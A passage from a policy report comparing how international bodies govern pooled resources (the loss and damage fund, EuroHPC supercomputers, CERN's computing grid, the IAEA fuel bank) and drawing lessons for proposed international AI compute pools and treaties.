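The most bitter dispute was over whether the World Bank should host the loss and damage fund. The United States and other developed countries favored the Bank because it already had legal standing, financial systems and staff rules. They could point to the GCF, which took about five years to become fully operational. Developing countries objected that the Bank mostly lends, while they wanted grants, and that the United States is its largest shareholder. They also worried about hosting fees and about access for countries such as Cuba that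 are not members of the Bank.

The committee designing the fund broke up without agreement in October 2023 and compromised a few weeks later. The parties invited the Bank to host the fund for an interim period of four years, on conditions. The main ones were that:

- the board, not the Bank, would select the executive director
- the fund would apply its own eligibility criteria
- the fund's Governing Instrument would prevail where it differed from the Bank's policies
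- developing countries could have direct access to the money through their own institutions, and communities could receive small grants
- the fund could work with partners other than development banks and UN agencies
- countries outside the Bank could receive money without a decision or waiver from the Bank's directors
- the trustee could accept contributions from many kinds of source and invest them
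- the fund's assets and secretariat would have the necessary immunities
- the Bank would charge reasonable costs

The Bank had six months to say whether it could accept these terms. If it refused, the board was to start looking for a country to host an independent fund. The parties had some leverage because they had set a deadline and named an alternative before negotiating the details.

The Bank accepted in June 2024 and signed the hosting and trustee agreements that November, so on paper it met the conditions. The fund's board chose its own executive director, Ibrahima Cheikh Diong, in September 2024, which is early evidence on the first condition. The promises on direct access and the use of other partners are harder to check, because keeping them depends on how the Bank's lawyers and financial staff treat actual payments.

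The Philippines passed a law in 2024 giving the board its own legal capacity. The board can therefore sign contracts without relying on its host institution for legal status, as the Adaptation Fund's board can through legal capacity granted by Germany.

The parties also planned for a separation. An independent evaluation will examine the Bank's performance at the end of the interim period. If the Bank has met the conditions, the parties can let it continue, with or without new terms; otherwise, they can turn the fund into a stand-alone institution. This is a better exit than the Adaptation Fund had, which renewed its "interim" services for well over a decade. But a fund that left would need new staff contracts and its own immunities, the problem that has slowed the GCF, so the parties may keep the Bank even if its performance is mediocre.

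### First allocations

The loss and damage fund is small. By the end of 2025, governments had pledged roughly $800 million and paid in about half. In April 2025 the board set aside $250 million for a first phase, enough for 12 to 50 projects with grants of $5 million to $20 million each. It reserved at least half the money for the least developed countries and small island states. The board invited applications at the climate conference in Belém in November 2025 and scheduled its first approvals for July 2026.

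The United States gave up its seat on the loss and damage fund's board in March 2025. It had pledged only $17.5 million, compared with $100 million each from Germany and the United Arab Emirates, so the fund lost little income. The United States is still the largest shareholder of the World Bank, which hosts the fund. A state that leaves a fund's board may keep influence over the fund's host, so the hosting conditions still matter after the state leaves.

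### Who holds the six powers

| Power | Green Climate Fund | Loss and damage fund |
|---|---|---|
| Setting the rules | The climate conference gives guidance; the board writes the policies | The parties to the convention and the Paris Agreement give guidance; the board writes the policies, which prevail over the Bank's |
| Choosing and removing board members | Groups of countries, with 12 seats for each side | Groups of countries, with 12 seats for developed and 14 for developing countries |
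| Determining income | Contributors, in a replenishment every four years | Contributors, through voluntary pledges |
| Approving allocations | The board, by four-fifths if consensus fails and fewer than four members from either side object | The board, by four-fifths if consensus fails |
| Releasing the money | The fund's secretariat signs agreements and schedules payments; the World Bank holds the money as trustee | The World Bank as trustee, on the board's instructions |
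| Reversing decisions or replacing the board | The board reconsiders its own refusals; the conference can only send new guidance | The conferences can send new guidance and replace the host after the interim period, but cannot reverse a grant |

The climate conference could in theory stop using the GCF and name another institution to carry out its financial work, as the biodiversity conference may do with the GEF. But the GCF is a separate legal entity with its own contribution agreements, so its money would not automatically transfer to the new institution. The parties can change the loss and damage fund's host while keeping its board.

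## Shared supercomputers and the nuclear fuel bank

The World Bank, as trustee, has little to gain by withholding a climate fund's money. But a supercomputer or a stock of uranium is located in a country that may have its own uses for it. One body may have the right to allocate it while another has custody, and the value of that right depends on what the host could do by refusing to cooperate.

### EuroHPC's machines and their hosts

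The European High Performance Computing Joint Undertaking, or EuroHPC, is a public body in Luxembourg that buys supercomputers with money from the European Union and more than 30 participating countries. Under *Council Regulation (EU) 2021/1173* (2021), EuroHPC owns its largest machines. The Union pays up to half the cost of buying and running each one, and the country that hosts it covers most or all of the rest, sometimes with partner countries. For mid-range machines, the Union pays up to 35%, and EuroHPC shares ownership with the countries that host or co-finance them. An amendment reproduced by EU Monitor sets terms for AI supercomputers that follow those for the largest machines.

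A hosting entity, usually a national computing centre, operates each EuroHPC supercomputer day to day under an agreement with EuroHPC. The agreement covers service quality, security and the accounting of computing hours, and every January the host must submit an audit report on how users spent the previous year's time. EU law governs the agreement, and disputes go to the Court of Justice of the European Union. A country that already hosts a large or mid-range machine normally has to wait five years before bidding for another, which prevents a few countries from hosting all of them.

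The JUPITER supercomputer, at the Jülich research centre in western Germany, has about 24,000 Nvidia chips. It cost about €500 million, including six years of operation. The European Union paid half, and the German federal government and the state of North Rhine-Westphalia paid a quarter each. If it ran day and night, JUPITER would provide about 210 million chip-hours a year.

### Dividing the hours before anyone votes

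The Union's share of a machine's time matches its share of the cost. The host country gets the remaining hours, or the countries that financed the machine agree on how to split them. At JUPITER, the Union and Germany each have about 105 million chip-hours a year. Germany allocates its half as it likes, and EuroHPC allocates the Union's half to users from any eligible country. A researcher in Malta can therefore use JUPITER even though Malta's government didn't help pay for it directly.

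Members that control their own share have less reason to fight over the common share. But in the AI example, the three large contributors pay four-fifths of the money, so a strict division by contribution would leave the nine small contributors with a fifth of the hours between them and no common share. EuroHPC has a common share because the Union's own budget pays for it, but a dozen treaty parties would have to create one deliberately.

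The Union holds half the votes on EuroHPC's Governing Board, however much it paid for a particular machine. If the board cannot reach consensus, the participating countries' half of the votes depends on the subject:

| Decision | How countries share their half of the votes | What a proposal needs |
|---|---|---|
| Access conditions for the Union's time on ordinary machines | Equally | The Union, plus at least half of the countries' votes |
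| Choice of host | EU member states only | The Union, plus 55% of those states with 65% of their population |
| Buying, selling or retiring a particular machine | In proportion to what each country contributed to it | 75% of all votes |

Countries that help pay for a supercomputer get extra votes over the machine itself, but not over who uses the Union's share of its computing time. Germany made the whole national contribution to JUPITER, so it has 50% of the votes on selling the machine. Neither Germany nor the Union can reach the required 75% alone. When the board decides who may use the Union's half of the computing time, Germany has less than 2% of the vote, the same as a country that paid nothing for JUPITER.

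### How a proposal gets hours

The EuroHPC Governing Board writes the access rules and leaves most decisions on individual applications to reviewers. EuroHPC JU (2021), a presentation of the access policy, describes open calls reviewed by independent experts as the main route to access. A researcher applies online for computing time on a particular system, the experts assess the proposal, and the hosting centre opens an account if the proposal is successful.

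Regular access has two deadlines a year, according to *Access to the EuroHPCJU supercomputers* (2025), a presentation by the Czech computing centre IT4Innovations. EuroHPC JU promises year-long access starting within four months of the deadline. If the deadlines are six months apart, a researcher who just misses one could wait ten months, which is too long to test an AI system due for release in a month.

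The AI tracks are faster. For AI projects in science, IT4Innovations lists a review time of one month after the deadline and awards of 20,000 to 90,000 node-hours over six months. A node is one of the many computers inside a supercomputer, and JUPITER's main nodes have four AI chips each. The largest award would keep about 20 such nodes, or 80 chips, running continuously for six months. That would be useful for studying an existing model but is far too little to train one of the largest.

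Companies can apply through separate tracks. The two smallest, Playground and Fast Lane, accept applications at any time, and the Large Scale track has two deadlines a month, according to EuroHPC JU. IT4Innovations lists fixed awards of 5,000 chip-hours for one to three months. Pelegrin (2026), a presentation on EuroHPC's AI programme, says these tracks give priority to start-ups and other small firms, with little paperwork. Time under EuroHPC's access calls is free, but users must report on their work afterwards. Purely commercial users pay market prices and can have at most 20% of the Union's time on each machine.

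Fixed-size awards and rolling deadlines reduce the time chips sit idle between board meetings. They also give staff and reviewers much of the power to approve allocations. The board can change the criteria later, but recipients will already have used the compute hours awarded under the old ones.

The board can reserve computing time, without competition, for projects that are strategic for the Union. EuroHPC JU's *Decision of the Governing Board of the EuroHPC Joint Undertaking No 65/2024* (2024) endorsed the executive director's choice of Destination Earth, a programme to build a detailed computer model of the planet, for 2025–2026. The Union can also request immediate access for emergencies, security or defence, and the executive director must grant it. A similar clause in an AI treaty would let a safety team test a suspect model within days, but it would also let whoever declares the emergency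 push other researchers out of the queue.

### The 2026 rules for AI

By June 2026, EuroHPC was overseeing 19 "AI factories", which combine supercomputers with support for companies and researchers (EuroHPC JU, 2026). Pelegrin expects the largest to have about 25,000 advanced AI chips each. *Council Regulation (EU) 2026/150* (Council of the European Union, 2026) adds "AI gigafactories", with at least three to four times as many chips as the most powerful factories.

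Private consortia will own most of these facilities. The Union pays up to 17% of the capital cost of the computing equipment, or buys access time worth the same amount, and one or more countries must at least match it. If the equipment cost €3 billion and the Union and the countries each contributed 17%, each share would be €510 million. The consortium would pay the remaining €1.98 billion and the cost of running the facility.

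In that case the Union would get 17% of the time. EuroHPC would own the matching share of the equipment for at least five years, and if ownership then passed to the consortium, the Union would receive the equipment's remaining value as extra hours. That protects the Union's investment, but the chips would be old by then, so the extra hours may be of little use to researchers working on new models.

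With only 17% of the capital, the Union cannot rely on ownership to control a gigafactory. The regulation therefore creates a public governance body for each one, consisting of the European Commission and the countries that pay. The consortium needs this body's approval to change the facility's ownership or strategic purpose, move critical assets outside the Union, or sign security-sensitive access deals with foreign companies. Otherwise, the consortium manages the facility itself.

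Only EU member states vote alongside the Union on access conditions for gigafactories, under the 55% and 65% thresholds. Non-EU participants such as Norway have no vote on these conditions, though they do for ordinary machines. The new regulation also drops the 2021 requirement that EuroHPC supercomputers "focus on civilian applications".

The Union may give free computing time to projects that build openly available frontier models, and it must reserve computing resources for research it funds. The regulation does not set aside resources specifically for AI safety, so safety researchers would compete with everyone else unless the board classified their work as strategic.

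### What a EuroHPC host could do by refusing

If the Jülich centre locked out the Union's users, EuroHPC would still own JUPITER and could sue under the hosting agreement. But a court case could take a year or more, and EuroHPC could not move thousands of water-cooled computers to another country in the meantime. Germany also pays half the running costs, so it could disrupt JUPITER's operation by withholding money for electricity.

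Germany has a reason to keep the machine running because half of the hours are its own. It has no technical reason to treat both halves alike, since an operator can block one group's accounts and leave another's open. A lockout is unlikely because Germany belongs to the EU, which has shared courts, a shared budget and future machines to bid for. An AI treaty among a dozen states would provide weaker restraints, or none.

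### The collider's computing grid

CERN, the model for many proposed AI laboratories, has its Large Hadron Collider near Geneva, but most of the computers that analyse the collider's data are elsewhere. According to WLCG (2023), a strategy document from the Worldwide LHC Computing Grid, the network has more than a million processor cores and an exabyte (a billion gigabytes) of storage at 165 sites in 42 countries. National funding agencies buy the machines, keep them in their own countries and pledge part of their capacity to the network each year.

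The collider's four large experiments, ATLAS, CMS, ALICE and LHCb, each estimate how much processing, disk and tape they will need. The Computing Resources Scrutiny Group, a panel of outside experts, checks these estimates. A review board of funding agencies then compares them with what countries have offered.

In spring 2026, the review left the requests from ATLAS and LHCb unchanged, while CMS and ALICE discussed cuts on the order of 10 petabytes, mostly disk, according to WLCG. Ten petabytes is about 1% of the grid's storage in 2023. The review board met in late April, and countries had until 14 September to enter their pledges for 2027, according to WLCG (2026).

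The small cuts could mean that the scrutiny group is lenient, or that the experiments ask for reasonable amounts because they know the group will check. Either way, the group has an easier task than the experts who estimate the ozone fund's needs. It can compare a request with the collider's running schedule and the experiment's past use, and nobody has to decide whether one experiment's physics is worth more than another's.

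Countries pledge capacity to particular experiments, usually ones their own physicists work on. Like the earmarks Graham and Serdaru found in climate finance, these pledges encourage countries to contribute, but an experiment with fewer rich members can end up short of capacity even if the grid as a whole has enough.

### Pledged and delivered capacity

The grid can fall short when countries pledge less than the experiments need, which the review board can see months ahead. It can also fall short when a centre delivers less than its country pledged, perhaps because a purchase was late or prices rose. A fixed budget buys less when prices rise, so in 2026 WLCG's managers asked centres for early information on what they were paying for equipment, even under confidentiality agreements.

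The experiments have usually received more processing power than countries pledged, because centres let them use spare computers and the experiments add machines of their own. Disk space is scarcer, since a centre can lend idle processors overnight but can't easily lend a disk that holds somebody else's data. The processing surplus is weaker evidence of generosity than it seems, because a cautious agency will pledge only what it is sure it can deliver.

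A country that falls short faces no fine, and the grid's memorandum of understanding is not legally binding. WLCG's *Sample MoU* sets minimum levels of capacity and service for members, so a centre that stayed below them could lose its membership. Usually, the funding agency only has to explain the shortfall to the other agencies on the review board, while other centres cover part of the gap and the experiment runs fewer simulations or keeps fewer copies of its data.

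This works partly because a country that delivers less than it promised hurts its own physicists. A company or government that pledged AI chips for safety research would have less incentive to deliver them, particularly if the research might delay its own products.

### A centre in Russia

A country that refuses to cooperate with the grid can withdraw its entire contribution, because it both owns the machines and has custody of them. CERN protects itself by spreading data and work over many sites, so that one country's refusal does not stop an experiment.

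The CERN Council let its cooperation agreement with Russia expire in November 2024 but kept its agreement with the Joint Institute for Nuclear Research, an international organisation in the Russian town of Dubna. WLCG's *ATCF Mumbai 2024* (2024) reports that the institute's memorandum remained valid. The institute continued to serve as a major computing centre for CMS and a smaller one for the other experiments. Its separate legal status made this possible, but its machines were still in Russia, where the authorities could have cut their power or connections.

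The experiments could tolerate that risk because computers can process most particle collisions separately, and another centre can repeat a lost job. Many AI safety tests divide up in the same way, but training a large model requires thousands of chips to exchange results constantly over very fast connections. The chips are usually at one site, so the whole run stops if that site's host refuses.

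The grid is also still adapting to graphics processors, the chips most AI systems use. Its pledges have traditionally covered ordinary processors, disk and tape. In 2026, WLCG set up a group to discuss graphics processors, while a separate task force worked on how countries should plan and pledge resources.

### The fuel bank in Kazakhstan

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) owns a reserve of low-enriched uranium at the Ulba Metallurgical Plant in eastern Kazakhstan. The uranium can be made into fuel for ordinary nuclear power plants, and the reserve is a backup for countries whose supplier cuts them off for political or other exceptional reasons. A country with a reliable backup has less reason to build its own enrichment plant, which could also make material for weapons.

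In 2006, the Nuclear Threat Initiative, an American non-profit organisation, offered $50 million from the investor Warren Buffett for the fuel bank if governments added $100 million. The United States gave about $50 million, the European Union promised up to €25 million, the United Arab Emirates and Kuwait gave $10 million each, and Norway gave $5 million. Kazakhstan added $400,000 and agreed to cover storage costs. None of the donors received extra votes or a right to draw on the uranium.

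The IAEA's Board of Governors, a general council of 35 countries, approved the bank in December 2010. Twenty-eight members voted in favour, none voted against and six abstained. Some developing countries worried that suppliers would later use the bank as a reason to deny them their own enrichment technology. The board therefore stated in its decision that using the bank does not require a country to give up any rights.

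The agency signed the host agreement with Kazakhstan in 2015 and received the uranium in two shipments in late 2019. The stock is about 90 tonnes of uranium hexafluoride, which a factory must convert to another chemical form before making fuel. This is enough to fill one typical large reactor, or to refuel it about three times, since operators replace only part of the fuel at once.

### Criteria fixed in advance

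The IAEA board fixed the eligibility criteria before there was any uranium to ask for:

- The country must face a supply disruption at a nuclear power plant because of exceptional circumstances, and be unable to buy fuel on the market or obtain it from another government.
- The IAEA must have concluded that the country has not diverted declared nuclear material, and the board must not be considering any issue about the country's compliance with inspections.
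- The country must have an agreement in force that allows IAEA inspections of all its peaceful nuclear activities.

A country sends its request to the IAEA's director general, who checks it against these criteria. If the country qualifies, it signs a supply agreement and pays the market price in advance. The director general can then order the release without a board vote. The IAEA uses the payment to refill the bank.

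The board gave up the power to approve each allocation because a country that has lost its supplier for political reasons would not trust a vote that included the supplier and its allies. But the second criterion returns some of that power, since a country is ineligible while the board is considering its compliance with inspections. A majority of members could in principle use this to block a request, though they would need to raise a plausible safeguards question.

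No country is known to have drawn on the bank. It may have reassured governments without ever releasing any uranium, but there is no good way to measure that. The commercial market is also large, and paying customers have rarely gone without supply. The release procedure is still untested, including the part that depends on Kazakhstan.

### What Kazakhstan agreed to

Kazakhstan provides the building, guards and staff, and its safety and security laws apply at the site. Kazakhstan accepts that the IAEA owns the uranium and must let the agency move it in and out. The IAEA also negotiated transit agreements with Russia and China, because a release order would be little use if neighbouring countries blocked the shipment.

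Kazakhstan could still refuse to release the uranium, and the director general has no police force to make the country comply. But Kazakhstan would gain little from keeping it. The stock is worth a small fraction of what the country earns as the world's largest uranium producer, and taking it would frighten the customers who buy the rest of its uranium. Turning the stock into reactor fuel would take months, and inspectors who know exactly how many cylinders should be there would be watching.

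Russia offers a similar reserve at Angarsk, in Siberia, under a 2010 agreement with the IAEA. Russia owns the uranium until the agency calls for it, and has promised in advance to issue the export licences. If Russia refused to release the uranium, the IAEA could object that Russia had broken its promise. The agency would have a stronger legal claim in Kazakhstan, where it owns the material, but ownership would not get the uranium out any faster.

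### Who holds the six powers

| Power | EuroHPC | Collider grid | Fuel bank |
|---|---|---|---|
| Setting the rules | The Governing Board, within EU regulations | CERN and the funding agencies, through the memorandum | The IAEA Board of Governors, in advance |
| Choosing and removing board members | The Commission and each country appoint their own | Each funding agency sends its own representatives | The outgoing board designates some members; all IAEA member states elect the others |
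| Determining income | The EU budget and matching national contributions | Each country's yearly pledge | Donors paid for the first stock; users pay to refill it |
| Approving allocations | Reviewers and staff for the Union's share; the host country for its own | Countries choose experiments, which choose the work | The director general, under fixed criteria |
| Releasing the machine time or material | The host's computing centre | National computing centres | The director general orders it; the Kazakh operator hands it over |
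| Reversing decisions or replacing the board | The Governing Board can change access conditions | Countries can change their next pledge | The Board of Governors can change the criteria |

In all three cases, people on the host's territory ultimately hold the fifth power. The IAEA's position is stronger than it appears in the table, mainly because its host has no urgent use for the uranium.

### Why AI chips are harder to protect

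Uranium in a sealed cylinder will be just as useful in ten years, but AI chips lose value quickly as faster ones replace them. Suppose a pool's chips lose a third of their value each year. A host that withheld them for a year and returned them undamaged would still have cost the pool a third of its investment, and a court order to return them would not recover the lost year.

The host could also use the chips immediately. If it controlled 10,000 chips and could rent them out for $2 an hour each, it would earn $480,000 a day by excluding the pool's researchers. It might earn far more by using them for its own AI development during a race with a competitor. The host would therefore be most tempted to refuse access when demand for computing is highest, which is also when safety researchers are likely to need the chips most.

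Small refusals would be hard to detect. An inspector can count fuel cylinders and check their seals, but used chip-hours leave only records, which the operator normally keeps. A host could describe an outage as maintenance, or run the pool's jobs more slowly than its own. A yearly audit like EuroHPC's might find this long after a researcher had missed the chance to test a model before its release. An AI pool would need continuous records that the host could not alter.

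Custody also gives a host access to information. The operator of a data centre may be able to copy the models on its machines, or see which weaknesses researchers have found in a rival's system. Kazakhstan, by contrast, learns almost nothing by storing uranium. Even if a treaty reserved every chip-hour for the allocation board, developers might refuse to send their models because they didn't trust the host.

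Spreading the chips over several countries, as the collider's grid does, would limit the damage from any one refusal. But it would rule out some of the largest experiments, and a developer would have to trust every host that received a copy of its model.

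## Proposed and newly founded international AI bodies

A treaty could also leave AI chips with their owners and control how they are used. The most detailed draft so far, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), takes this approach. Scher and colleagues work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit, and believe that AI much smarter than humans could cause human extinction. Their treaty would stop anyone from building such AI until researchers know how to do so safely, which could take decades.

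Other proposals would pool funding or compute, but they contain much less detail about who would make the decisions. A UN fund and a new organisation in Shanghai, both officially backed, are mainly meant to spread access to AI.

### Two governments and a technical body

Under the draft, member states form a coalition with two organs. The Executive Council initially has only the United States and China as members. The Coalition Technical Body, led by a Director-General, tracks AI chips, coordinates checks on how owners use them and oversees limits on research. The draft doesn't provide for a decision-making meeting of all the parties.

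The Council sets policy, adopts the budget, approves special inspections and appoints the Director-General for a four-year term, renewable once. It makes all these decisions by consensus, so with two members, both must agree before anything changes.

The Technical Body can act faster, because its decisions stand unless a Council member vetoes them. Either the United States or China can veto a decision alone. The Director-General can also change some limits immediately if waiting would create a security risk, but these changes lapse after 30 days unless the Council approves them.

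If researchers found a way to train equally capable models with a tenth of the computing power, the Director-General could cut the legal limit on training to a tenth that same day. If China approved the new limit but the United States did not, the old limit would return a month later, even though the discovery would still be available to anyone who had read about it.

The Council can recall the Director-General, but this also appears to need consensus. China could not remove a Director-General whom it had lost confidence in but the United States supported, though it could veto the Technical Body's decisions one after another. Article III, which sets up these organs, also has no rule for who takes over if a Director-General's term ends and the two governments can't agree on a successor. The GEF avoids this problem for its Council seats by keeping the sitting member in office.

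Council members would fund the coalition's regular budget through assessed contributions, on a scale they agree among themselves. At first, the United States and China would therefore pay all of it, and either could block a new budget by withholding consent. Other parties would contribute nothing to it, but they would have to find and register their own countries' chips.

### Permission to use a chip

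The draft bans training runs that use more than 10²⁴ calculations in total and requires approval for those that use between 10²² and 10²⁴. Sixteen of Nvidia's H100 chips, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025, would take roughly a week to reach the lower limit and two years to reach the upper one.

A group of hospitals in Brazil might want to train a medical model with 10²³ calculations, which would take 160 of these chips about a week. Brazil would have to report the run in advance and give the Technical Body's staff supervised access to the code and data. The hospitals could use only training methods on an approved list. American and Chinese inspectors would then visit the data centre, and both groups would have to approve the run in writing. The Technical Body could still pause training if the model showed worrying abilities.

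The Director-General can create exemptions for work such as medical technology, self-driving vehicles and safety evaluations. An exemption can make approval the default for medium-sized training runs, or allow supervised runs above the size at which the ban applies. Either Council member can veto an exemption. A safety researcher who needed a very large training run would therefore need the Director-General to create an exemption and neither of the two governments on the Council to veto it.

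Private owners can keep their chips, but within 120 days each party must place every cluster with more computing capacity than 16 H100s in a declared facility that inspectors can visit. Large data centres can stay where they are, while owners of smaller clusters may have to move their chips to a larger centre and use them remotely. After that, the Technical Body must approve any transfer of chips.

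Host countries would therefore keep custody, as they do with EuroHPC's supercomputers and the computers in CERN's grid. Scher and colleagues argue that putting the chips in fewer, known places would make them easier for other parties to disable if a government kept breaking the rules. The threat of this might deter a host from training a banned model, but it wouldn't help a researcher whom the host had locked out, because nobody could use the disabled chips.

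### Why only two members, and what the others would get

Scher and colleagues start with the United States and China because most leading AI developers are in those two countries, and no agreement would work without both. They also want rule changes to need the agreement of only a few governments, since AI methods can change quickly. The two countries would each have a veto because they do not trust each other. Neither government would accept limits that the other could loosen or tighten alone, and each would keep using its own intelligence agencies to check compliance.

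These are good reasons to give the two governments a veto, but weaker reasons to deny everyone else a vote. A country outside the Council would have to register its chips, admit inspectors and ask two foreign governments for permission to train a medium-sized model. The Council can invite parties of its choice to join its debates and can show them sensitive information. The coalition must also provide a forum for all parties to consult each other, but the draft gives that forum no power to make decisions.

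The Council's stated precedent is the IAEA's Board of Governors, which is much larger and includes developing countries. A two-member council would have given no vote to any of the countries that worried about the nuclear fuel bank.

Taiwan makes most of the world's AI chips, but it would struggle to join a treaty that includes China because its status is disputed. Scher and colleagues suggest that it could declare itself bound by the agreement and accept inspections, as it does with the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. The AI treaty would then regulate Taiwan's most important industry without giving Taiwan a formal vote.

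Other countries have some bargaining power. Scher and colleagues estimate that if only the United States and China stopped, the next developer would probably catch up within a couple of years. The treaty therefore needs the others, much as the ozone treaty needed China and India in 1990. The draft's supporters could offer them security and access to AI infrastructure for permitted uses, and could impose economic sanctions if they refused.

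The Council can add members, but the draft would give each one a veto, so each addition would make new decisions harder to reach. One option would be to add members without vetoes. For example, elected members could vote on the budget and the choice of Director-General, while only the United States and China kept a veto over the training limits. Scher and colleagues leave the Council's eventual membership to negotiation.

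They also accept that neither government is worried enough to sign such a treaty yet, and suggest starting with smaller steps to build confidence. For now, the draft is more useful as an example of the powers a coalition would need to control chips it doesn't own. It doesn't create a fund or shared compute for safety research, so countries that wanted either would need a separate agreement.

### An allied project with one decision-maker

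Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, describes four institutions that could develop one after another. Governments would first regulate large training runs at home. An International AI Agency, modelled on the IAEA, would then write common standards, check compliance and help countries gain access to AI. Under a Secure Chips Agreement, only countries that met the agency's standards could import the most advanced chips.

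The agency's assessment of a country's regulation would therefore also decide whether that country could buy chips. Like the fuel bank's requirement that a country be in good standing with inspectors, this would tie something the country badly needs to a technical judgement, giving governments a strong incentive to comply and an equally strong one to influence the agency.

Through Belfield's fourth institution, the United States and its allies would pool money to build very large computing clusters with private companies and use them to train the most advanced models. The allies could include Britain, Canada, France, the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Taiwan. Like most proposals for joint laboratories, this one is mainly about building powerful AI, though Belfield argues that a project with a clear lead would have more time for safety work.

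He considers three ways for the members to decide: by unanimous agreement, by one vote per state, or by giving larger contributors more votes, as the World Bank does. He attributes the first rule to the UN Security Council, but the Council needs nine of its 15 votes and no veto from a permanent member. He thinks each rule would risk either deadlock or the United States being outvoted, so he expects the US government to make the decisions after notifying or consulting the other participants.

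That forecast is probably realistic, but it weakens his case for the project, because there is only one decision-maker if the allies are merely consulted. He ranks an allied project above a purely American or private one for legitimacy and safety, partly because several democratic governments would take part and there would be "several decision-makers".

Belfield replies that allies could still raise objections and withdraw if the project ignored them. The United States would want to avoid that, since Dutch, South Korean, Japanese and Taiwanese companies make equipment and chips it needs. He also considers whether the allies could threaten to build a rival project without the United States. But he doubts that East Asian governments would risk the American military support they rely on, so the threat is not very credible.

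Withdrawal would also be expensive because the clusters would be in the United States, where American security agencies would protect them. An ally that left could stop future payments and supplies, but it could not take its share of the chips home. Belfield wants the project to begin with a pilot and expand in stages, with a new investment decision every year or two. Allies would have the most leverage at those decisions, before each new cluster is built, much as contributors do in a replenishment.

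Member countries could get access to the trained model in two ways. Their users could reach it over the internet through a central service, or the project could send the model's weights to licensed companies or public agencies in each country, which would run it themselves. The central service is more secure against theft, but its operator could cut off an ally within minutes. A licensed copy would be much harder to take back, so allies that had little say over training could at least count on keeping the model.

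### CERN as a model for AI safety research

The AI Safety Project that Ho and colleagues proposed in 2023 is closer to a pool of compute for safety research. They expected governments such as the United States and Britain to lead it, together with AI companies and civil society groups, and thought it should have "exceptional leaders and governance structures". They did not propose a voting rule or a budget, or say who would decide between competing requests for compute.

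Under the proposal, the project would publish its safety findings for everyone, while its members could jointly own other inventions or license them cheaply. This is a sensible division, since states that don't pay for the research can still use it to make AI safer, and members get something extra for their money. It doesn't settle the difficult cases, such as a testing method that also shows how to make a model more dangerous.

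Ho and colleagues propose that the project get access to companies' models through negotiated agreements. Four of the 11 authors worked at Google DeepMind or OpenAI, so they presumably knew how reluctant developers would be. The paper also raises the concern that the project could draw safety researchers away from the companies, where those researchers can see new systems being built, and suggests that they could hold posts at both. They would then help govern or run a project that tests their employers' products, so the project would need rules on conflicts of interest.

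Each CERN member state has one vote, however much it pays, as Curl (2024) notes in *A Financial Primer on a New International AI Organization*. He suggests that an AI organisation could likewise separate votes from payments to give developing countries more influence. In the example of a dozen states, this would let the nine small contributors outvote the three that pay for most of the pool.

CERN's members can accept that partly because a disputed physics experiment rarely threatens anyone's security. Belfield argues that AI is different because the same system can have civilian and military uses and spies would want to steal it. He therefore thinks a joint American and Chinese project is neither feasible nor desirable. His argument applies most strongly to a laboratory that trains the world's most powerful models. A laboratory that tested existing models or studied older ones would have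 fewer secrets worth stealing, and rival governments might be able to share it.

CERN's gradual growth may be easier to copy. Its members paid for a series of increasingly powerful particle accelerators, and each one gave them experience of working together before they committed to the next. AI safety researchers could similarly begin with a modest cluster and a few shared tests. But CERN's members had decades to do this, while AI chips may be out of date in a few years.

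Belfield cites a 2024 report that the European Commission was looking at proposals, explicitly inspired by CERN, for €100 billion of AI research over five to seven years, or about €14 billion to €20 billion a year. The EU's AI gigafactories, by contrast, will mostly belong to private consortia.

### What the bodies would cost

Curl estimated the cost of an international AI organisation from the budgets of 20 existing ones, including the International Space Station and the UN's climate science panel:

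| Main task | Estimated cost per year |
|---|---|
| Building scientific consensus | $5 million to $50 million |
| Coordinating policy | $50 million to $500 million |
| Enforcing standards | $50 million to $500 million |
| Managing large-scale risks and crises | $100 million to $1 billion |
| Joint research | $1 billion to $10 billion |
| Sharing the benefits of AI | $1 billion to $10 billion |

The ranges are wide, and some of the organisations are poor comparisons, since the cost of a space station is a poor guide to the price of chips. The estimates also date from October 2024, and Belfield expected the cost of the largest clusters to rise about tenfold with each generation of models. On his figures, a project that tried to stay at the frontier could soon need hundreds of billions of dollars in total, far more than Curl's highest estimate for joint research.

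A body that only studied risks would be much cheaper. Curl points out that its researchers would mostly test and adjust existing models, which takes far less computing power than training new ones. The Allen Institute for AI, a non-profit laboratory in Seattle, was spending about $30 million a year on computing at the time. In the example, the dozen states plan to raise $200 million a year, more than six times that amount, though this would also have to pay for staff. If only $40 million arrived, it would cover one such laboratory's computing and leave about $10 million for everything else.

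### Who should pay, and what happens if they don't

Curl wants mandatory contributions to cover an AI organisation's core work, so that it could carry on if every voluntary donor left. He expects the organisation to make decisions that upset its members, particularly the United States or China, which would be difficult if those members could cut off its money. His main example of this risk is the World Health Organization, which gets more than three-quarters of its budget from voluntary contributions. Some observers thought it delayed declaring an emergency over the coronavirus because it feared losing Chinese contributions.

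The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's draft formally follows Curl's advice, since its regular budget comes from assessed contributions. But only two governments would pay these contributions, and either could block the budget. A larger number of voluntary donors might well be more reliable.

Curl also thinks members should pay according to what they gain. The International Maritime Organization charges states by the size of their merchant fleets, and the World Trade Organization charges them by their share of trade. For joint AI research, he suggests basing contributions on each country's number of researchers or published papers, with a limit on what any one member pays. If CERN charged by personnel, Italy would pay more than Germany despite having a smaller economy, because Italians made up 16.1% of personnel and Germans 9.3%.

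Counting researchers would be a poor fit for safety work, because everyone benefits from safer AI and a state could lower its bill by sending fewer people. The closest equivalent to a merchant fleet is a country's stock of AI chips. If the three large contributors in the example owned four-fifths of the chips, they would owe four-fifths of the budget, and their share would fall as other countries built data centres. Governments would have an incentive to underreport their chips, so the scale would need a reliable register.

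When members fall behind on their payments, Curl recommends being flexible with those that can't pay and penalising those that refuse to. CERN suspended Greece's fees during its debt crisis in 2011 and let it remain a member, but the UN took away Lebanon's vote in 2023. An AI organisation could suspend a member's access to computing power, scientific reports or model tests.

Locking a member out of the shared machines could work better than any penalty available to the ozone fund, whose contributors receive no money that the fund could withhold. Members of an AI pool would want to use the machines themselves. The penalty would be weakest against a member that hosted the machines, because the pool would be asking that member to lock out its own researchers.

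Curl accepts that some voluntary contributions will come with earmarks. He borrows three rules from the legal scholar Kristina Daugirdas: require a minimum number of donors for each project, cap the share that any donor can provide, and decide in advance which conditions are acceptable. With a 30% cap, a $100 million programme would need at least four donors, so no government could buy its own research programme. A cap can also leave a useful project underfunded, particularly in a fund with only three rich members.

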